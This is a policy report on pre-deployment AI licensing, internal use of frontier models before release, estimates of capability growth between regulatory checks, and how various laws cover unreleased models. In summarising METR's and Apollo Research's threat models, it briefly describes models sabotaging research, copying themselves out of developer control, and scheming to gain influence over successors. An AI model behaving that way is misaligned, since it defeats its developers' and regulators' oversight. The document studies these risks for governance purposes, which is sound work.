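# Pre-deployment AI licensing and capability jumps inside developers before release

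## What a licence before release covers, and what happens before it applies

Pre-deployment licensing of artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal rule that forbids anyone to deploy an AI model until a public authority has approved it. Governments already regulate some other dangerous products this way. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this general method approval regulation, in which a company must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it gets permission to market a product. AI licensing proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

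Most of the proposals tie approval either to release or to training that passes a set size. Release means making the model available to anyone outside the developer, including selected partners. Before release, the developer can use the model internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, which may be much stronger. Whoever designs a licence has to ask whether it would catch such a capability jump, meaning a gain in what a model can do that is large compared with the gains officials expect between two checks.

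### From pretraining to release

A large language model is trained in a sequence of stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such sequence in unusual detail. The team's largest model has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 23.6 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

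In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage took most of the computing power. Mid-training continued this process on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including records of AI agents at work, and increased the length of text the model could handle. In post-training, the team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic checker scores the outcome. The team merged the five into one model in a few minutes, then filled the remaining gaps with a last round of training on worked demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

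During training, the team saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a particular moment. Anyone who has a checkpoint can test or use it as it is. The team published 68 of them for this model. Training therefore produces a series of usable models, each usually somewhat better than the last, so the model doesn't come into existence on a single day.

A licensing duty takes effect at a trigger, which can be an event or a measurement. One kind of trigger is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a common figure is 10^26. Developers that cross such a threshold will usually do so during pretraining, before the model has had most of its practice at long tasks, though heavy use of reinforcement learning could delay the crossing. Many capable models never cross it. For the K2 model, with 23.6 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training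 tokens, the standard rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives an estimate of about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the threshold.

A threshold in a law can determine which models the law covers, or when a developer's duty begins. If a law requires developers to get approval before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold determines only which models are covered, and the duty still begins at release.

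Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how a leading US developer handled a commercial model before release. During training, Anthropic took snapshots and kept a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards. Because early signs suggested the model was very strong, the company spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) before letting staff use it widely. This was its first such review before internal use. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced access for a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only.

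Internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that built it without releasing it, began on 24 February. The time from that first use to release, called the internal lead, was 42 days. The table shows where each kind of trigger would fall.

| Stage | What the developer holds | Licence required at release | Duty that begins at a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Early checkpoints with broad knowledge | Not yet in force | Usually begins here, if it begins at all |
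| Mid-training and post-training | Checkpoints with growing skill at long tasks | Not yet in force | No new event |
| Internal deployment | A working model, sometimes without safeguards | Not yet in force | No new event |
| Release | The version for outsiders | Begins | No new event |

Neither trigger applies when a developer starts using a model internally. A developer might have to apply for a release licence some weeks before release, but applying does not stop its staff from using the model in the meantime. The definition of release also needs an exception for outside testers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government bodies and other groups for evaluation, and a law that counted this as release would forbid the testing that approval depends on.

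### What makes a rule a licence

Unlike similar arrangements, a licence makes the developer wait if the authority does nothing. Under a notification duty, the developer tells the authority what it plans and can then proceed. A transparency duty requires the developer to publish or hand over information, such as test results or its safety policy. The authority can punish a false or missing disclosure but has no power over the model itself. In a voluntary review, the developer lets outsiders test the model but is free to ignore their findings.

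A government can introduce these duties in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path for the United States in which companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually need a regulator's approval to start one. Only the last step is a licence, and it covers training rather than release. The paper argues that sharing an assessment would add little burden, because frontier runs are expensive and companies already plan and check them at length.

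That is plausible for the paperwork, but it leaves open how much the authority would learn. Anthropic itself saw how strong Mythos Preview was likely to be only once training was under way, so officials could have learned from a notice filed before training that a large model was coming, but not that it would be a jump in capability.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for both the development and the release of models above a capability threshold. Asked for specific reforms, he first proposed a new agency that would license all work above a given level of capability and could revoke licences. He added that the scheme was meant for more powerful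 future systems, not the models of the day.

Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, plus an agency able to recall products afterwards. That review would not cover internal use. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular high-risk uses over rules for the technology, and saw no need for a new agency. Under her approach, the rules would cover internal use only if lawmakers listed something like AI research as a high-risk use.

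Altman also told the senators that building a very powerful AI in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, and gave this as a reason for releasing models step by step. A licence on release is in some tension with that approach, because a rule that makes release slower or less certain gives a developer one more reason to keep a model internal.

Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 listed authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one, and doubted that a deployment licence would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before deployment. Developers also use models internally and try them out on paid testers first,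 which blurs the line between development and deployment. And developers may never intend to deploy some models widely, because they want to use them to make other things to sell.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a development licence could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They pointed to two precedents in US law that apply before a product reaches the market. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. They also suggested assessing models partway through training and avoiding large jumps between one generation and the next. A possible first threshold for the most advanced models was 10^26 training operations, perhaps more than any developer had used by then.

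The 2023 paper supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities and where other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that rules on development could slow down safety research, entrench the largest companies and leave an understaffed regulator dependent on the firms it oversees. These drawbacks are greater for a development licence than for a deployment licence, because a development licence affects research that may never lead to a product. That may be part of why proposals so often cover only release, although the paper had already made the case against that limit.

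### The objection that risk starts earlier

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the case at length in January 2025. Testing before sale suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. In METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* the argument is that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in three ways:

- Outsiders may steal the model, or the secrets needed to build one like it.
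- Employees may misuse it for their own ends.
- The model may pursue goals its developer never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control. This could happen during internal use or even during training.

A test before release does little about the first danger, and if it happens after internal use has begun, it comes too late for the other two. METR asked for tests of dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, along with better forecasts, stronger security, monitoring inside the company and more disclosure. It still considered testing before release probably necessary and useful against many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime.

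METR notes in a footnote that a company that stops using a model ends the risk from its use, but someone can still steal the trained model. So a licence for internal use does not reduce the risk of theft, however early it applies. Only conditions on security, or on training the model in the first place, can do that.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examined internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). They expected internal models to differ from released ones in three ways. Safeguards may be weaker, partly because they often reduce capability. Access is privileged, and the users may include other AI systems as well as staff. The company may also apply the model to its most valuable work, above all AI research, with permission to read the company's code and to write and run new code on its machines.

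*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two main threats from companies using AI to automate their own research. In the first, the model doing the research is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals, and it gains resources and influence over its successors. Apollo Research's summary of the paper describes a loop in which a model helps with research, the research produces a better model, and the better model takes over the research. The second threat does not require the model to misbehave. A company whose research speeds up sharply could gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing, and in the extreme case a few people could use that power to overthrow a government.

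Stix and colleagues said that much of their account was speculative because companies disclosed very little. They could show that developers sometimes have models long before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview has since added some evidence. The 24-hour review was meant to prevent damage to the company's internal infrastructure, so the model evidently had contact with it, and Anthropic reports that early internal versions took a few problematic actions. Its findings are evidence against a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, at least for April 2026. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research and judged that the model could not compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic was less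 confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Altman told the Senate that OpenAI spent the half-year before GPT-4's release testing the model and making it safer. That period was therefore both a safety measure and an internal lead. A licence that requires longer testing before release will tend to lengthen the lead, unless it also limits what the developer may do with the model during testing.

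### Four conditions for a licence to bind

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace the difficulty to product law, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins and that duties start when a product enters the market. They argue that what a company does internally with its best model today shapes which models the public gets later, and how soon. They find three gaps in current rules, concerning scope, one-off assessments and information, which correspond fairly closely to the first three conditions below. The fourth condition comes from the incentives that Stix and colleagues describe.

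1. **The law reaches the model.** Its terms have to cover a model that the developer uses but has not released, and may never release. An exemption for research can undo this if AI research is the very thing the model is doing.
2. **The authority learns of the jump.** A released model leaves traces, such as user reports, press coverage and tests by independent researchers. An internal model leaves almost none, so officials depend on what the developer tells them or on someone placed to see for themselves.
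3. **The authority decides before the developer has used the gain.** Suppose a sixty-day review of Mythos Preview had begun on 24 February, with internal use allowed meanwhile. It would have ended on 25 April, after two months in which the model could have contributed to its successor. How much a developer can gain in such a period depends on the rate of internal progress.
4. **The developer cannot profitably avoid the rule.** Selling access to a model brings in revenue, but a model that does the work of scarce AI researchers may be worth more to a company that keeps it to itself. If refusing a licence costs the developer only the right to sell, it may accept the refusal and carry on.

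A licence has to meet all four conditions. If a statute explicitly covers internal use but leaves the developer to judge when a change is large enough to report, it meets the first condition but may well fail the second. A fully informed authority still fails the third if it needs three months to decide and the developer can train a successor in two.

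## Estimating how far a model can advance between two official checks

Developers rarely publish how fast their internal models improve, so licence designers have to infer the pace, mostly from tests of released models.

### Time horizons

METR publishes the best-known measurements. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model has a time horizon of eight hours if it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

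In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Before the recent speed-up, horizons doubled roughly every seven months, according to *When AI builds itself*, an article by Anthropic's in-house institute.

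METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizons. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although few people attempted some tasks and nobody succeeded at others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the estimated growth between two checks. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

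The trend also describes only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. This limit is less reassuring for internal use than for most other uses, because programs can also check much of the engineering in AI research.

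### Growth during a review

If a quantity doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over t days. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The table gives the growth in time horizon over three intervals, assuming the older pace, the current pace or twice the current pace.

| Doubling time | 30 days | 90 days | 182 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 days (the earlier trend) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
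| 110 days (METR, November 2026) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 55 days (twice the current pace) | 1.5 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

Under the earlier trend, an authority that checked twice a year would have found horizons 1.8 times as long at each check. Now it would have to check every 90 days to see the same growth. On the current trend, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 48 hours after 90 days and 85 hours after half a year.

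To limit growth between checks to a factor of G, a designer can set the interval to at most D × log₂(G) days, where D is the doubling time in days. If G is 1.5, the longest interval is 64 days at the current pace and 32 days if the pace doubles.

The interval starts when the developer saves the checkpoint that officials test, which may be well before officials open the file. If testers need 30 days and officials take another 90 to decide, the evidence is 120 days old when officials decide, long enough for a 2.1-fold gain on the current trend. Even Claude Mythos Preview's 42-day internal lead corresponds to a 1.3-fold gain.

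None of these factors measures danger. An increase from 27 hours to 48 might change nothing that a regulator cares about, or it might let the model do the one task that the licence's conditions depended on.

### Why a smooth trend can understate a jump

The formula spreads progress evenly over time, but models arrive one by one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, shows how much this can matter. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

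Anthropic's scores rose along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored about 153, and Mythos Preview, released 61 days later, scored about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, an official would have expected a gain of 2.6 points in that time. The actual gain was 8 points, about six months' progress at that rate. With a 50% safety margin, the official would have allowed for 3.9 points, less than half the actual gain.

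The estimated acceleration also depends on where the analyst puts the break in the trend. Anthropic calculated that growth sped up 1.86-fold if the break comes at Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6. A longer period averages the jump with more of the slower months around it. But the 8-point figure comes from two scores read off a chart, and a lull can follow one large model, so the figure is better evidence that jumps happen than of how large the next one will be.

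Public data also leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's newer internal models do not fit the view that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, after which progress returned to its old pace, though a reader who saw only the public models could conclude this.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest public evidence on internal models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani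 (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is Anthropic's ECI score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

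METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Models could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders can follow the benchmark argument, but they have to trust METR for much of the rest. METR itself says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

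METR's time-horizon trend comes from recent models, so it already includes at least part of the acceleration. Halving the 110-day doubling time because of this assessment would count that part twice. The 55-day row in the table describes a further doubling of the pace of progress.

### Anthropic's threshold determination

A few days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through the company's stock-market filings.

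Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says is not close. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will bring further acceleration. Such a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

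On 9 November the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the second relied on a forecast rather than on that model alone.

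The timing had been in dispute for months. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

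For a regulator, the most useful part of the filings may be Anthropic's admission, added on 2 November, that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. Benchmark scores become available only after the research that produced them, so if a company with all of its own data noticed late, an authority working from published scores will notice even later. Forecasts could give earlier warning, but Anthropic redacted the forecasts that outsiders would need to judge this forecast.

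### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster progress

Developers' figures on AI-written code suggest speed-ups much larger than a factor of two. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

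Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes half the working week and becomes instantaneous, a researcher who keeps the same mix of work can at most double their output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models of the eightfold figure. All of them imply that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

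Surveys show a similar gap between speed and value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI tools made them three times as fast at the median, but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether this can be literally true. If it were, the company would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought that very unlikely at the time.

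Even a real gain in labour gets diluted on its way to capability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the software. If compute grows at its old rate and total progress doubles, software has to make up the difference by improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (This range fits a case in which software used to supply between half and two thirds of progress.)
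2. Software improves through experiments, which need both researchers and compute. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for software, which takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the boost needed today is tenfold.

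The amount of code written can rise eightfold while the rate of capability growth only doubles. A regulator who used the increase in code to estimate the increase in capability growth would set review periods several times too short.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts this kind of model but attributes much of the acceleration to compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's version, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means computing power for experiments. Four times the labour with the same compute gives about 2.1 times the progress. A company whose researchers became much more productive would have good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which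 is a different quantity. If Tadepalli is right, an authority could slow the growth between checks by limiting compute for experiments, even if it could do little about the use of AI for coding.

### Models of a software-driven takeoff

The pace discussed so far has roughly doubled, and it could keep rising if better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the best-known version of this idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research nonprofit. They consider what would happen if AI could do all of the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

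How far a model can advance between two official checks depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. More efficient software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, which adds to research effort, but new ideas also become harder to find. When r is above 1, the extra effort more than makes up for the difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before.

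In the simplest form of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, so progress speeds up until it approaches some physical or practical limit. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% more time and the acceleration fades. Eth and Davidson thought it plausible that r is above 1. In a later paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such a process would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

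Taking the seven-month doubling as the normal pace, three years of progress in one year would mean a 2.4-fold gain over a 90-day review, and ten years in one would mean a gain of about 19-fold. These are averages over the year. If progress accelerated, more growth would occur during the last review of the year than during the first, so an authority could not fix the review period in advance and expect it to stay adequate.

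Both Forethought estimates start from full automation, which METR found Anthropic had not reached. Cotra thinks the compounding may begin earlier, and that naively extrapolating the current acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

### The case for slower change

The main objection to these models is that research requires experiments, which need chips. With Tadepalli's exponents and a fixed supply of compute, labour counts for only 0.55 of the research input, so r would have to exceed about 1.8, rather than 1, for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson has replied that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips supports more experiments over time. The size of this effect is hard to judge from outside, and Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks.

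Anthropic also describes a scenario in which chip production, electricity or a lack of good research judgement slows progress, though it considers this unlikely. It says that most advances come from many small experiments rather than rare insights, and that its models are getting better at choosing what to try next. In 129 research sessions where the human had taken a wrong turn, an AI judge preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had erred, so these figures are better evidence of the trend than of who has the better judgement.

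Data from actual work give the sceptics more support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the company's measures of code and experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that in November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times those measured internally at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

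A constant gap would not change the growth calculation, because it would multiply every horizon by the same factor. But Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, so task lengths in real work grew more slowly than projected. If the true doubling time were twice METR's, horizons would grow 1.3-fold during a 90-day review instead of 1.8-fold.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended work. On this view, an authority reviewing a release has more time than the capability curves suggest, because hospitals,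 banks and ministries take years to adopt a new tool. The argument is weaker for internal deployment, because a frontier developer doesn't have to wait for outside customers to change their habits. At Anthropic, the share of code written by AI rose from almost none to most in about fifteen months.

The disagreement about takeoff is narrower than it may sound, since both sides give it a probability that a regulator can't dismiss. In a November debate published in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

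This uncertainty matters more when the interval between checks is longer. If the pace doubles unexpectedly, growth over 30 days rises from 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold, but growth over half a year rises from 3.1-fold to 9.9-fold. Frequent checks therefore work tolerably well under either forecast, provided that testers can learn enough in the time. A careful test of a model that works on week-long tasks may take weeks. An authority that needs 90 days could require the developer to hold back internal use of the new model until it decides. If internal use continues during the review, a limit on the permitted gain in capability would adapt to a change of pace better than a fixed number of days, but officials would need up-to-date measurements from inside the company to enforce it.

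## Checking whether a law reaches a model that is never released

A licence cannot limit internal gains unless the law covers a model that its developer uses but never releases. Few statutes settle this in one sentence. The answer usually depends on four provisions, often many pages apart, and a reader can check them in this order:

1. Find the word that starts the main duties, such as "deploy", "place on the market" or "provide a service", and read its definition. If the definition requires an outside recipient, internal use does not start those duties.
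2. Read the research exemption. It may protect the work of building a model, or the work that a finished model does. If it protects the work of finished models, it could exempt AI research, the internal use that matters most for capability jumps.
3. Search the rest of the text for internal use. Some laws define deployment narrowly and then regulate internal use under a separate heading.
4. Find the sanction, and ask what a developer would lose by ignoring the internal duty. A ban on sales does not hurt a company that had no plans to sell.

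Kwon and Casper made the most detailed comparison of this kind in January 2026. They identified three gaps: scope ambiguity, static compliance criteria and information asymmetry. Scope comes first in practice, because a developer whose model is outside the law doesn't have to pass any checks or file any reports.

In their account, a law's scope becomes ambiguous when research exemptions have unclear edges, when definitions of deployment may leave out internal use, and when provisions let a company set its own thresholds. Scope is hard to define because using a model to write training code is both useful work for the company and part of development. Regulating all such use would burden ordinary experiments, while exempting all of it would let developers describe almost any use as research.

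To compare the laws, suppose a Californian developer with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds every compute threshold in the laws discussed here. Fifty researchers, some in New York and Dublin, supervise thousands of copies of the model, which design experiments and write training code for its successor. The company plans to sell the successor but will never release this model.

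### Rules that begin when outsiders get access

China's rules most clearly exclude a model that is never released. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. In practice, providers wait for officials to accept the filing before they launch, which makes this regime closer to a release licence than the other four. Yet a Chinese developer with the same research model could use it for years without filing anything under these rules.

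The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is harder to interpret. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. The bill would ban deployment of a system until its developer had met these duties, but it would not require any particular test result, so the ban falls short of a licensing requirement.

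The bill defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so internal use cannot breach the ban. The duty to take part is broader. It applies to anyone who designs, produces or owns an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and it can begin as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run. Kwon and Casper think this arguably covers a system that does internal research, if such research counts as use in commerce. A developer could object that the model never leaves its own servers, but that would be difficult to argue if its researchers use the model to build a product for national sale.

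The bill's text doesn't support Kwon and Casper's further conclusion that it has no enforcement mechanism for systems that stay inside the company. Section 4(c) sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking either the ban or the duty to take part, so a developer that refused to submit the research model would owe the fine even if it never released anything. Kwon and Casper make a better point about detection, which is that the department can request materials only from developers it knows about and would have no reason to ask about a purely internal system.

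None of this is law. PolicySoup's summary page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. In the text that Counsel Stack publishes, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A reader who stopped at that definition would conclude that the research model is outside the law. But other provisions deal with internal use directly. As Kwon and Casper set them out, a large developer has to:

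- explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight;
- explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
- state in incident reports whether an incident involved internal use;
- send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter.

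New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has nearly the same provisions. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers have no duties under it yet.

The December version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from deploying a frontier model until they had put safeguards in place, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The amended version drops that provision, the one that most resembled a licence condition, and relies on transparency duties that the state's attorney general can enforce in court. It keeps the wording on extensive internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align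 More Closely with California Law*.

The consultancy ML Strategies reads both state laws as covering models that a developer uses only internally, and the text of the laws supports this reading. New York's act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and its heavier duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both conditions hold as long as the New York staff keep using the research model. If the company restricted the model to California, it might avoid New York's law but not California's.

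### What "use it extensively internally" might mean

Neither state defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper say it could refer to how long or how heavily the company uses the model, how far it has integrated the model into its systems, or how much it relies on the results.

The research model's use could count as marginal or heavy, depending on how it is measured. Its fifty human users are a tiny share of the staff at a large developer, so its use is marginal by headcount, but it may be the company's most heavily used model by computing power. Counting users makes sense for an office assistant, which helps one person at a time, but not much sense for automated AI research, where a few people may supervise thousands of copies and most instructions to a copy may come from another copy.

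The phrase also implies that someone makes a decision. A company may instead start with a small trial, give the model access to more code each week, and find after two months that its researchers depend on it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer can set a clear decision point, but Anthropic chose both that point and the length of the review.

Even so, the missing definition probably has a limited effect, because in the provisions that Kwon and Casper quote, "extensively" qualifies only the review that comes with a decision to use the model. The quarterly summary and the duty to manage risks from internal use have no such qualifier. A developer that called its use limited might skip the review, but it would still have to explain how it manages the risk.

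Both laws have a more serious weakness, which even a perfect definition of "extensively" would not fix. Under both laws, the developer writes the framework, sets its own risk thresholds and decides whether it has met them. State officials can act against a company that breaks its own framework or fails to publish one, but they cannot order it to wait.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, limits "deploy" to giving third parties access. But it would also require large developers to explain how they determine "whether to internally utilize such model", with no minimum amount of use. It covers developers based on their spending as well as their revenue, which would help it reach a company that earns little because it keeps its best models to itself.

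Federal law could also weaken the state provisions. DWT notes that the Trump administration's National Policy Framework for AI calls on Congress to override state laws that regulate "AI development". That term could easily cover a developer's internal use of its models for AI research.

### The case that the EU Act covers internal models

The European Union's AI Act does not make clear whether it covers internal deployment. The fullest analysis is Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026). Pistillo also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

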